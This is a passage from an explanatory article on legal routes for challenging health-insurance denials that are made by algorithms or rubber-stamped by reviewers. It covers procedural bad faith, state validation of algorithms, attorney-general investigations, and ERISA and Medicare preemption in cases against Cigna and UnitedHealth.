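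Many people now confide in chatbots and report feeling understood, which may suggest that attitudes toward machines are changing. Schwarcz replies that a person who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision, whereas an insurer imposes its decision on someone who may be ill. That distinction is reasonable, but the research on fair process comes mainly from courts, workplaces, schools and police encounters, so applying it to insurance denials is partly an analogy. A patient whose denial letter has a doctor's signature may also not feel insulted until a reporter or lawyer reveals that the doctor never read the file, although Schwarcz counts the uncertainty as a harm too.

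Schwarcz proposes that courts give procedural failures more weight and treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human review as "powerful evidence of procedural bad faith." States could adopt a stronger version, following Washington State, that lets patients sue over an automated denial even if it was correct. In a weaker version, courts would treat the automation as initial proof that the insurer was reckless, which the insurer could rebut. Recklessness would still be only one part of the bad-faith inquiry.

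Nick van Terheyden won the external review of his denied blood test, so he could have shown that the denial was wrong. Under the weaker form, evidence that a Cigna doctor had spent about a second on his claim would then have helped him prove recklessness. A patient whose test was unnecessary could sue only under the stronger form, and a jury would have to set damages for the lack of a proper review.

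Schwarcz is most concerned about claims that no human being has meaningfully considered, so the proposal's focus on automation suits PxDx better than Aetna's process. At Aetna, on Jay Ken Iinuma's first account, a nurse read the records. A court concerned that no doctor had read them would have to extend the rule to summaries written by people.

#### Many patients, one workflow

Bad-faith claims are usually hard to bring as class actions because whether a denial was reasonable depends on each patient's condition and policy. Procedural claims have more in common because everyone whose claim went through the same system could ask the same questions: whether the insurer sent a whole category of claims through an algorithm, what the reviewers did, whether they had the authority and incentive to disagree, and what the insurer knew about errors. Schwarcz sees this reasoning in the class actions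 over PxDx and nH Predict.

Class actions would matter most for small bills, which are poorly suited to malpractice claims. At $100 each, Cigna's more than 300,000 PxDx denials would total over $30 million. Some questions would still differ from patient to patient, including how much distress the denial caused and, in states that require proof on this point, whether the denial was correct. Schwarcz presents the prospect of large class actions as a possible drawback of the proposal because it could raise premiums.

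#### Would the market or the courts do better?

Insurers compete for customers, so they might preserve human review without new law if customers valued it enough. Customers who didn't value it could buy cheaper policies with more automation. Schwarcz doubts this would work because people choosing a policy can't see how an insurer handles claims, and few imagine their own future claims in any detail. One insurer's automated denials may also reduce trust in insurance generally, a loss the insurer shares with its competitors.

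Schwarcz adds that no insurer seems to advertise lower premiums in exchange for fully automated decisions. That may mean customers wouldn't want that trade, but insurers could have other reasons for not advertising their denials. The proposal would still let insurers save money by automating approvals. Lemonade, which mainly sells property insurance, reported that about 55% of its claim approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025.

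Lawsuits about process could also be slow and unpredictable. Whether a reviewer exercised independent judgment is a question of fact, so a judge often couldn't dismiss the case before both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. Insurers with fair procedures might settle to avoid the expense. Schwarcz concedes that no institution has yet defined meaningful review, but thinks courts could start with the extreme cases, in which reviewers have no real time, information, authority or incentive to disagree. PxDx would be a good first case. Cigna's four-minute reviews would be much harder to judge, and a court could leave them until it had seen more cases.

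### Testing coverage algorithms before insurers use them

A bad-faith suit begins after a patient has lost coverage. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, would instead require developers to show that a coverage algorithm works before any insurer uses it.

Oliva first looked to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews certain medical software as a device. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* explains that software that decides whether an insurer will pay for care usually faces no such review. Companies often cite trade secrecy when outsiders ask to examine it. Oliva has argued that the FDA already has authority over these programs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025). If others doubt that authority, the agency could treat a program that controls access to treatment as having a medical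 purpose, or Congress could amend the law.

Oliva's newer article, forthcoming in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027, proposes that states oversee coverage algorithms under a model law called the Algorithm Validation Act. As Monahan (2026) describes it in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, the law would require developers to validate an algorithm before anyone could use it, and a specialist state office would then monitor its performance. Developers would also have to disclose enough for patients to appeal effectively, and the law would include a private right to sue.

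To validate a program like nH Predict, the state office might collect the records of 1,000 past patients and ask independent specialists when each could safely have left the nursing home. It would then compare their answers with the program's projections. If the program would have sent 150 of those patients home too early, the developer would have to fix it or justify the difference. The specialists would sometimes disagree, but their judgment would be a better benchmark than an insurer's old decisions, which include its mistakes.

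The office would need to monitor each program because a program that passes such a test can do worse later. Its developers might update it, or an insurer might use it for patients older or sicker than those in the test. The office could look for these problems in denials, appeals and reports of harm.

Oliva would staff the new offices with data scientists, biostatisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers. She considers existing insurance departments poorly equipped to evaluate complex AI. Schwarcz is also wary of insurance regulators but prefers to rely on courts, because regulators have limited resources, must watch insurers' solvency and may become too close to the industry. A new office could face the same pressures once the industry started lobbying it.

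The duties would fall on software vendors rather than health plans, so a program would have to meet the same standard whichever plan used it. Oliva also hopes that this design would be easier to defend under ERISA than a law aimed at employer plans. But the law would have to cover insurers that develop their own software. Cigna's own staff created the PxDx list, and naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group. If "vendor" meant only an outside seller, an insurer could avoid the law by bringing the work in-house.

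Patients would find it difficult to hold software makers liable in an ordinary lawsuit. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article, explains that contracts limiting liability and the rules of negligence and product liability make it harder to hold AI developers responsible for the harm their products cause. The vendor of a coverage algorithm could also argue that its program only made a recommendation, which the insurer chose to use and a doctor chose to sign. A statutory right to sue could prevent that defense by making it a violation to sell an unvalidated program.

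Public Citizen's *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Coverage* puts the duties on the software's buyers rather than its sellers. It covers companies that decide or advise on payment and use such software, directly or through someone else. These companies would have to ensure that the software relied on each patient's own clinical history, among other information. An insurer could not avoid these duties by hiring a contractor, but a small plan might have no practical way to check a large vendor's product.

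Industry may object that testing would discourage innovation. Oliva answers that keeping a clinically unsound algorithm off the market is "a regulatory success." A small company with a sound program but no money for a validation study would be a harder case, because the expense of testing could favor the large insurers that already have their own software.

Federal politics are a more immediate obstacle. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal AI policy, as Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation* explains. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that legal scholars questioned whether the administration could override state laws without Congress. Even so, the prospect of a federal lawsuit could discourage a state legislature from setting up a new office.

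A few determined states could still have national influence. Oliva suggests in *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage* that insurers facing different rules across the country might support a single national standard. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in Medicaid, vendors and managed care companies often build products to meet the strictest standard that applies to them.

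Testing the program would not show how an insurer uses it. Even if nH Predict's projections were accurate on average, an insurer could tell reviewers to end coverage on the projected day, which would be wrong for every patient who recovered more slowly than average. The plaintiffs in Minnesota complain largely about this kind of use, and they allege that staff were pressured.

### Attorneys general and consumer-protection law

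State attorneys general can investigate insurers under consumer-protection laws, which forbid deceptive business practices. They don't have to wait for an injured patient to find a lawyer, and they can demand internal documents before deciding whether to sue. In rubber-stamp cases, an insurer may have deceived a patient if it promised medical review, or sent a letter implying that a doctor had considered the case, when no such review took place.

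Texas opened three such investigations within about five weeks in 2026. The one closest to rubber-stamp review concerns Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas and its parent company. Attorney General Ken Paxton is examining how the insurer describes its approvals and denials, and whether it rejected claims "without adequate review" (Mackey, 2026, *AG Paxton launches investigation of Blue Cross Blue Shield*). According to one complaint, administrative denials delayed a newborn's transfer to a suitable hospital.

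Paxton announced an investigation of UnitedHealth Group on October 5. His office demanded evidence of possible violations of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other state laws, and cited reports that the company had paid nursing homes to keep its members out of the hospital (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). In another complaint, a patient received a letter approving a procedure at an Austin surgery center, had the procedure, and then received a second letter withdrawing the approval. The inquiry will also consider whether the company's coverage decisions improperly interfere with doctors' medical judgment (Mullick, 2026, *Texas AG Ken Paxton investigates UnitedHealth over coverage denials*).

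These are allegations, and the state has not established that UnitedHealth broke the law. Neither main complaint involves an algorithm or a doctor who failed to read a file. Paxton's office could still uncover rubber-stamping if it obtained records of how long reviewers spent on cases and how often they rejected a proposed denial.

The third investigation concerns TriWest, a contractor that manages health benefits for military families in the western United States. *Texas investigates TriWest over TRICARE denials*, published by Becker's, reports allegations that TriWest wrongly claimed some members had other insurance. If the allegations are true, the denials rested on false claims about coverage, which are easier to prove than poor medical judgment.

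An attorney general has wide discretion over whom to investigate. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded records from two drug companies in 2022 as part of a political campaign against gender-affirming care for minors. He was running for the US Senate when he opened his inquiries into insurers. That doesn't make the complaints against the insurers less serious, but patients cannot count on the next attorney general to pursue them.

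A consumer-protection case may also lead an insurer to change its denial letters without improving its reviews. If the deception is a false claim that a doctor reviewed the file, the insurer could cure it by admitting that software made the decision. The patient would still have no coverage. Where state law requires a clinician's review, the admission would at least give regulators clear evidence of a violation.

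### Who pays, what they must prove and what changes

| Route | Who pays | What a plaintiff or the state must show | What is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice suit against the reviewer | The reviewer, or an employer that covers the reviewer | Duty, careless review, causation and injury | Care taken over denials that could cause serious injury |
| Bad-faith suit under most states' current rule | The insurer | A wrongful denial, plus unreasonable conduct | Denials that are hard to defend |
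| Schwarcz's stronger form of procedural bad faith | The insurer | Automated denial without meaningful human review | Quotas, staffing and reviewers' authority |
| Oliva's product regulation | The vendor | Violation of the testing or disclosure rules | The software's design and accuracy |
| Attorney-general case | The insurer | A deceptive or otherwise unlawful practice | What the insurer tells patients, and perhaps how it reviews claims |

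The routes aimed at insurers have a clear advantage over reviewer liability when the problem is the workload. In the earlier example, doubling the time per request would cost $100,000 a year, which a reviewer has no power to authorize. A company facing a class action over its review times can approve that spending and make the change for all its reviewers at once.

Holding the reviewer liable has an advantage when the company's process is sound on paper. If an insurer allows 20 minutes for a case and a doctor signs after 20 seconds, the insurer may have done little wrong beyond failing to notice, but the doctor knew what had happened. A licensing board could discipline that doctor even if nobody was hurt.

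A state can use several routes together, and the same evidence would often help in all of them. Records showing that reviewers almost never reject a proposed denial could support an attorney general's investigation, prompt a new test of the software and help a patient prove bad faith. A court would still need to know whether the reviewers agreed because the software was accurate or because they could lose their jobs for disagreeing.

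Combining the routes could also make it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility. The reviewer could blame the insurer's quota, the insurer could blame the vendor, and the vendor could say that a doctor made the final decision. A state could protect the patient by making the insurer pay the full damages first and letting it recover a share from the vendor. It could also specify that state approval of the software is no defense to a claim about how the insurer used it. Otherwise, an insurer might cite the state's certificate to justify ending coverage on the day the software projected.

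Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system rather than just adding a human to the process. For coverage denials, that suggests dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. The vendor would be responsible for the program's accuracy, the insurer for the time, information and incentives it gives reviewers, and the reviewer for signing a denial without examining the case. Holding the reviewer responsible would be fair only if they could realistically refuse to sign, so the same law would need to protect doctors like Day from losing their jobs for taking longer than four minutes.

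## The case against new liability

Insurers reject the premise behind all these proposals. They argue that a reviewer decides what a policy pays for, the treating clinician decides what care to give, and a patient who disagrees with the reviewer can appeal. Opponents of liability also warn that more lawsuits would push reviewers to approve care that patients don't need, and that everyone who buys insurance would pay for it.

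### Paying for care and providing it

Charles Kahn III of the Health Insurance Association of America responded to state boards' efforts to discipline doctors like John Murphy by arguing that medical directors judge only what the policy should pay for. "Medical directors are not telling the patient what to do," he said. California Healthline's *HMO Liability* also reports that Murphy believed he did patients a favor by refusing to cover unnecessary procedures.

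An insurance policy is a contract with limits, and somebody has to apply them. After a denial, the patient still has a treating clinician who has examined them, can recommend the treatment, and is professionally responsible for their care. According to Paterick, the treating doctor must then explain the options and the medical risks of going without care, and dropping a patient who can't pay may count as abandonment.

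According to California Healthline, Thomas Stevens, the executive officer of Mississippi's licensing board, replied that medical directors know they affect the patient's choice by "taking away the money." An oncologist can still recommend a drug that costs $15,000 a month, but few patients can afford it. Courts in Arizona and Missouri have rejected the insurers' argument in cases where a reviewer judged a patient's medical need.

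Survey evidence supports Stevens, but it comes from physicians. In the AMA's 2023 survey of 1,000 doctors, 78% said prior authorization at least sometimes led patients to abandon treatment. Doctors who resent the paperwork may overestimate the problem, and patients may give up because of delays as well as denials. The 78% is also a share of doctors rather than patients, and nearly every doctor could truthfully give that answer even if only one patient in 100 gave up.

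The coverage argument is strongest when no medical judgment is involved, as when a policy excludes fertility treatment for everyone. It is much weaker when a reviewer tells a patient that another week in the hospital is medically unnecessary.

### The right to question a doctor's judgment

Insurers have good legal authority for disagreeing with treating clinicians. In January 1976, Bruce Van Vranken, a family doctor, hospitalized John Sarchett for three days. Sarchett was tired and disoriented, and his blood counts were low. Van Vranken feared a bleeding ulcer or leukemia. Blue Shield paid for the doctor and the tests but refused to pay the $1,203.05 hospital bill. It pointed out that Van Vranken had let Sarchett walk around and eat the regular hospital diet, and had not ordered the repeated blood counts it would expect for a suspected bleed.

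The trial judge ruled that the policy didn't say who decided medical necessity, so Blue Shield had to accept the treating doctor's judgment. The jury awarded Sarchett the cost of his stay and another $100,000, most of it punitive damages.

In *Sarchett v. Blue Shield of California* (1987), four of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of California held that an insurer may contest a treating doctor's view of medical necessity. They reasoned that if treating doctors always had the final word, a few would inevitably order too much care, and insurers would then raise premiums or stop offering plans that let patients choose any doctor. Medicare and Medi-Cal also reviewed care after the fact, so the majority declined to find such review contrary to public policy. Justice Stanley Mosk wrote in dissent that patients cannot judge their doctors' advice, so they reasonably expect insurers to accept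 it unless the policy clearly says otherwise.

*Sarchett* strongly supports utilization review but offers little support for rubber-stamping. Blue Shield claimed only a right to contest the bill, leaving the final decision to an impartial committee, an arbitrator or a court. The majority also told courts to resolve doubts in favor of coverage, and expected few cases in which a doctor's judgment was "so plainly unreasonable" that the insurer could refuse to pay. A reviewer can hardly apply that test without finding out why the doctor ordered the care. Two years later, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Litigating health-care claims*, another California court required insurers to use a definition of medical necessity "consistent with community medical standards."

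Sarchett had already received his care, so the dispute was about money. The justices hoped that insurers would screen hospital admissions in advance to spare patients unexpected bills. Advance screening does this, but a mistaken refusal can then keep a sick person out of the hospital.

### Appeals instead of lawsuits

A successful appeal can get a patient the treatment, and the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. A successful lawsuit brings money instead, often years later. In Sarchett's case, the justices sent the dispute back for another trial eleven years after his hospital stay.

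But patients have to know that they can appeal. Blue Shield refused Sarchett's claim repeatedly over six months without telling him of his right to an impartial review. It eventually mentioned peer review to the hospital's review committee, but demanded more "solid" information first. The California Supreme Court found that this conduct "appears designed to mislead subscribers" into giving up their rights, and upheld the finding of bad faith on that point.

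Few patients appeal even now, and members of Congress raised this problem with insurance executives at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on January 22, 2026. According to Nimitz Health's newsletter summary, *ICYMI* (2026), Representative Kim Schrier described a stroke patient whose insurer called a hospital stay medically unnecessary and paid only after a year-long fight.

Stephen Hemsley, UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, answered criticism of the company's denial rates by saying that fewer than 2% of its interactions involved prior authorization. Representative Nanette Barragán countered with a KFF denial rate of 33%. The two figures measure different things, and Hemsley's is compatible with a large number of denials. If an insurer had 100 million interactions a year, 2% would be 2 million requests. If it denied one in eight of those, roughly UnitedHealth's rate in Medicare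 Advantage in 2024, it would issue 250,000 denials.

Appeals also don't help a patient whose condition worsens during the wait, and the first reviewer may learn nothing from them. At Cigna, Debby Day couldn't find out how often appeals reversed the doctors' decisions.

### Approving care to avoid a lawsuit

Liability for denials would make refusing a request legally riskier for reviewers than approving it. A patient who gets worse after a reviewer refuses a spinal operation may sue the reviewer, but a patient left in more pain by an unnecessary operation the reviewer approved will probably blame the surgeon. A reviewer worried about lawsuits would therefore approve doubtful requests, and some patients would suffer complications from surgery they never needed.

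Careful reviewers might not feel safe either, because a reviewer who reads every page can still lose to a badly injured plaintiff. Paterick considers the evidence "overwhelming" that Lois Wickline did not need to stay in the hospital longer, and attributes the $500,000 verdict to jurors' sympathy for a woman who had lost her leg. But the jury also heard her surgeon testify that a longer stay would have saved the leg, so sympathy may not be the whole explanation.

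The amount of defensive approval would depend on the liability rule. Reviewers would have good reason to approve anything doubtful if they were liable for every denial that a jury later considered wrong. But if the rule covered only harmful denials they had signed without examining the case, they could protect themselves by reading the file and recording their reasons.

Qualified clinicians might also stop doing reviews, as Francis Serbaroli feared they would if boards received frequent complaints. Nobody seems to have measured this risk. Contractors whose own insurance does not cover reviews would have the most to lose. Specialists with busy practices could leave most easily, and they are the reviewers that patients with rare diseases most need. Insurers could keep more reviewers by promising to cover their legal costs.

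New liability would probably slow decisions. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each case instead of four gets through half as many, so an insurer that didn't add reviewers would miss deadlines. It could avoid some of the delay by letting software approve more of the simple requests, leaving doctors more time for the doubtful ones.

Premiums would rise if insurers paid for more care. HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, reported that executives at the January 2026 hearings described insurance as essentially a pass-through, with 85% to 90% of premiums going to medical claims. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and spends $85 million on care. If reviewers who feared liability approved another $2 million of care, premiums would have to rise by about 2%. But if half of that care met the policy's terms, customers had already paid for that half, and only the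 other $1 million would be waste.

### Evidence from car insurance

The closest evidence on these predictions comes from car insurance. Economists have compared uninsured-motorist claims in states with different bad-faith laws. In these claims, people hurt by an uninsured driver seek payment from their own insurer. As in health insurance, the insurer may doubt how serious the injury is or whether the treatment was necessary.

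*The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions* (Browne, Pryor and Puelz, 2004) examined claims that more than 60 insurers closed in 1992 across 38 jurisdictions, 15 of which had no bad-faith remedy. After adjusting for injury severity, the use of lawyers and other factors, the study found that insurers paid more where the remedy existed. The increase was larger for people without a lawyer, which suggests that the laws affected routine claims as well as those heading to court. But the data covered only one year, and states with bad-faith laws may have differed in other ways that raised payments.

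*Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) later reduced that problem by using changes in the law over time. It examined accidents in 42 states between 1972 and 1997, when many states began to treat bad faith as a tort, a civil wrong that can bring damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages. The change increased settlements and made underpayment less likely, and the effect on settlements showed little sign of fading.

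Tennyson and Warfel analyzed nearly 6,000 claims from 1997 in *First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability*, a 2008 paper published by a trade group for insurers. They estimated that payments were 12.4% higher in states with tort liability, although policyholders there did not claim significantly more. They argue that insurers in those states had become reluctant to challenge doubtful claims, but the comparisons they use to support this do not adjust for other differences between the states.

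| Paid uninsured-motorist claims, 1997 | States with tort liability | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer had a medical professional audit the treatment and bills | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Insurer asked for an independent medical exam | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| No visible injury at the scene | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Worst injury was a sprain | 69.1% | 60.7% |

Sprains are easy to fake, and an independent exam is one of the better ways to catch a false claim, so the last three rows fit the theory that insurers paid claims they should have questioned. The first row is more encouraging for supporters of liability, because an audit means that somebody, usually a nurse, looked at the treatment. Tennyson and Warfel suggest, however, that the extra audits, which insurers mostly did in-house, may be wasteful bureaucracy. Underpayment also became less common, which suggests that insurers owed some of the extra money.

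Tort liability led to more litigation at first. Asmat and Tennyson (2016), in *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, found that in states with tort liability, about a third of the lawsuits closed in 1977 went to trial. By 1997, the share had dropped below 3%, lower than in other states. They conclude that a new rule makes outcomes hard to predict, so each side can believe it will win and refuse to settle. A law on coverage denials could shorten the period of uncertainty by stating what a reviewer must do before signing.

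Based on these studies, liability would likely lead health insurers to pay more often, but the 12.4% figure probably doesn't apply to them. Car insurers negotiate over sums that include pain and suffering, while a health insurer usually decides whether to cover a service at all. The bad-faith laws also targeted companies, not individual clinicians. And the studies measured payments after accidents, so they can't show whether the extra treatments that health reviewers approved would help or harm patients.

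Tennyson and Warfel prefer to treat bad faith as a breach of contract, with damages covering financial losses and distress but usually no punitive damages. A health insurer could then have to pay for the foreseeable harm of a wrongful denial without risking an occasional enormous verdict. But the insurer might also find careless review cheaper than hiring more doctors.

### What insurers say about AI

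Insurers also say critics misunderstand what their software does. At the House Ways and Means Committee's *Full Committee Hearing with Health Insurance CEOs* (2026), Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, said AI is "never used for a denial." KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* reports that the executives either denied using the most advanced technology to reject requests or avoided the subject. Cordani's statement could be true without answering the main complaint about Cigna, because the company does not count PxDx as AI. The statement also doesn't address whether a doctor reads a claim before denying it.

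Representative Robin Kelly said that Hemsley could not tell her whether AI was still improperly denying claims at UnitedHealth, according to a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Health insurance CEO can't commit to safe AI practices in Congressional hearing*. Two weeks after the hearings, UnitedHealth's Optum division announced a new prior authorization system and emphasized faster approvals.

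The industry's 2025 pledge that medical professionals would review clinical denials is more relevant to rubber-stamping than any statement about AI. Insurers presented the pledge as continuing their existing practice. If so, it would not have changed the four-minute reviews that Day described, since a doctor signed those denials too. Patients also cannot enforce a voluntary pledge in court.

The trade group AHIP wants a "consistent, national approach" to AI in place of separate state laws. By early 2026, at least six states had passed laws on insurers' use of AI: Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care.

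A national insurer has to build its systems around all of these laws. Only the federal government can regulate self-insured plans, so a federal standard could protect people whom state laws don't reach. The patchwork of state laws is a weaker objection to malpractice liability, since doctors and hospitals have always worked under malpractice rules that differ from state to state.

Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws, but it has not passed a national standard for insurers either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports regulating AI, said the real question was "should it be state or not at all?" If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring a clinician to examine each case before a denial, insurers would have their uniform rule, but patients in those six states would have less protection than they do now.

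## Which patients could sue

Whether a patient injured by a careless denial can sue usually depends on where they got their insurance. A judge may dismiss a state-law claim at the outset because federal law overrides, or preempts, many such claims. ERISA has this effect for most employer plans, and the Medicare statute has it for Medicare Advantage. A patient who bought an individual policy can still bring the ordinary state claims for malpractice and bad faith, though these are hard to prove.

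### What ERISA takes away and what it leaves

ERISA covers health plans sponsored by private employers but not most government or church plans. A public school teacher may therefore have claims that a factory worker with similar coverage does not.

ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. Courts apply this rule to lawsuits as well as statutes, so it normally blocks a negligence claim over how an insurer processed a request. An exception, the savings clause, preserves state laws that regulate insurance. If an employer buys coverage from an insurer, the exception can preserve a state rule that only a licensed clinician may deny care. But ERISA also bars states from treating self-insured plans as insurers, so the exception does not help members of those plans.

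Even a state insurance law that survives these clauses cannot give members of employer plans a new right to damages, because courts treat the remedies listed in ERISA as exclusive. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explains in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a state claim fails if it "duplicates, supplements, or supplants" those remedies.

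Members can still sue for the unpaid benefit, and the judge may award attorney's fees. They can also seek equitable relief, such as an order to stop an unlawful claims practice. This relief sometimes includes a "surcharge," a payment for losses caused by a breach of trust, but courts disagree about when members can get one.

Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025) describes the case of Frank Wurzbacher, who was taking costly injections for prostate cancer when his employer changed insurers. The new insurer refused to cover the injections and would pay in full only for surgical castration. He had the operation, and soon afterward the insurer reversed its decision. A successful lawsuit could have won him only coverage for injections he no longer needed.

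### The cases that closed the door

The US Supreme Court set the precedent in *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987). Everate Dedeaux had hurt his back at work, and his employer's disability insurer repeatedly stopped and restarted his payments. He sued under Mississippi law for emotional distress and punitive damages. The court held that ERISA barred the claims. Mississippi's bad-faith rule came from general contract and tort law, so the savings clause did not protect it. The court also reasoned that Congress had chosen ERISA's remedies carefully and did not want states to add to them.

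*Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992) applied this reasoning to a reviewer's medical judgment. Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her in the hospital for the last weeks of a high-risk pregnancy. United, which reviewed care for her employer's self-insured plan, approved ten hours a day of home nursing instead. The fetus went into distress and died while no nurse was there. The federal appeals court accepted that United had made a medical decision, but held that it had done so as part of a benefits decision, so ERISA blocked the parents' suit. The judges acknowledged that the ruling left the parents with no remedy for what may have been a serious error.

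*Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) seemed to offer a way around that result. Lori Pegram, an HMO doctor, found an inflamed mass in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen but had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at an HMO facility. Herdrich's appendix ruptured, and she won $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that the HMO's financial incentives to limit care violated ERISA, but the Supreme Court rejected that claim. The Court reasoned that an HMO doctor often decides what a patient needs and what the plan will cover in a single "mixed" judgment, and that Congress had not meant ERISA's fiduciary rules to govern such judgments. Some courts inferred that state malpractice law could govern them instead.

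Bonnie Cicio's lawyers used that inference against a reviewer. Her husband, Carmine, had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and in early 1998 his oncologist requested a double stem-cell transplant. Brent Spears, medical director of the HMO Vytra, refused it as experimental. Vytra approved a single transplant after an appeal, but by then Carmine Cicio was no longer a candidate for one, and he died that May. In *Cicio v. Does* (2003), a federal appeals court in New York allowed the malpractice claim to proceed because Spears might have made a mixed decision about treatment and coverage.

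The opening for such suits lasted about a year, until the Supreme Court decided *Aetna v. Davila* (2004). The case involved two suits under Texas's 1997 liability law, which required health insurers to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Juan Davila had a severe reaction to a cheaper painkiller he took after Aetna refused to pay for the one his doctor prescribed. Ruby Calad left the hospital after a hysterectomy because Cigna's discharge nurse would not approve a longer stay, and she had to return because of complications.

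The justices unanimously held that ERISA displaced both claims. The insurers' duty to the patients existed only because their plans promised benefits, so the suits were in substance about denied benefits. The court suggested that Davila and Calad could have paid for the care and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge for an emergency order. It limited *Pegram* to treating doctors and their employers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but urged Congress and the court to reconsider the law that produced it.

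The Supreme Court then set aside the *Cicio* ruling, and later in 2004 the appeals court dismissed the malpractice claim because Spears had not treated Cicio. Texas's law still applies to coverage outside ERISA, such as individual policies. FindLaw names Missouri as another state that extended malpractice liability to HMOs.

These rulings protect reviewers who act least like doctors. An HMO physician who examines a patient and wrongly withholds a test can be sued for malpractice, but a reviewer who never opens the file has not treated anyone. None of the decisions depended on how carefully the reviewer had worked, so a computer log showing an unopened file would not by itself revive an injury claim.

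### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

The log could still help members of employer plans challenge the insurer's process. The California class action over Cigna's PxDx program is testing such a challenge. Cigna's policies said a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the program.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument. He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. This is an unusually direct statement from a judge that a signature alone is not a review. But Drozd was deciding whether the suit could proceed, so he assumed the plaintiffs' account was true.

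The ruling allowed some plaintiffs to claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA to act in members' interests. They can seek an order changing how Cigna reviews claims. The court dismissed a separate claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their tests, but it allowed them to try again.

Some plaintiffs could also proceed under California's unfair competition law, based on a state rule that only a qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the savings clause preserved this rule because the rule limits the kind of insurance that companies can sell. No insurer in California can offer a lower premium for a plan that allows these denials without a clinician. But Cigna did not argue in this motion that ERISA's list of remedies was exclusive. That principle defeated Davila and Calad, and another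 insurer could win by raising it.

Proving that an algorithm was involved can be difficult. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had never received one. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not pursue the claims about the program. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, and partly for that reason two of his claims were too late. His fiduciary claim survived because its deadline depended on what he actually knew, and he said he had learned about the practice from ProPublica in 2023.

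The case was still in pretrial preparation in the second half of 2026. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one plaintiff in August, leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) had given them until October 15 to ask to represent a class. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides requested two more weeks and reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. Under either schedule, the arguments over class certification continue into 2027.

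### How Medicare law limits suits

Medicare Advantage members face a different barrier. Federal standards for these plans override "any State law or regulation" except licensing laws and laws on insurers' solvency. Until 2003, the statute overrode only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes. Courts have since applied the broader wording to ordinary lawsuits as well as state statutes.

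The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) cites a Montana case that resembles a malpractice suit. The patient alleged that UnitedHealthcare had made his condition worse by deciding too slowly. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that Medicare law preempted his negligence claim.

A member must also normally finish Medicare's appeals process before suing over benefits. In the nH Predict cases, that meant two rounds with an independent review organization, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council.

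#### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In the Minnesota case, Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from completing the appeals. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. If so, almost no patient could reach a court. Tunheim also accepted that later payment could not undo the injuries and deaths described in the complaint.

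Tunheim then dismissed most of the claims because they would regulate matters that Medicare already regulates. According to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, only the contract claim and a claim under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing survived. The implied covenant claim concerns how UnitedHealth carried out the contract and is separate from the tort claim for insurance bad faith, which he dismissed.

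The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth stated in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. A court can compare that promise with what happened without deciding what Medicare covers. This gives the plaintiffs a way to prove rubber-stamping, but it depends on wording that UnitedHealth could change for future members. Only federal regulators could then enforce Medicare's requirement of review by a health professional.

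#### *Barrows v. Humana*

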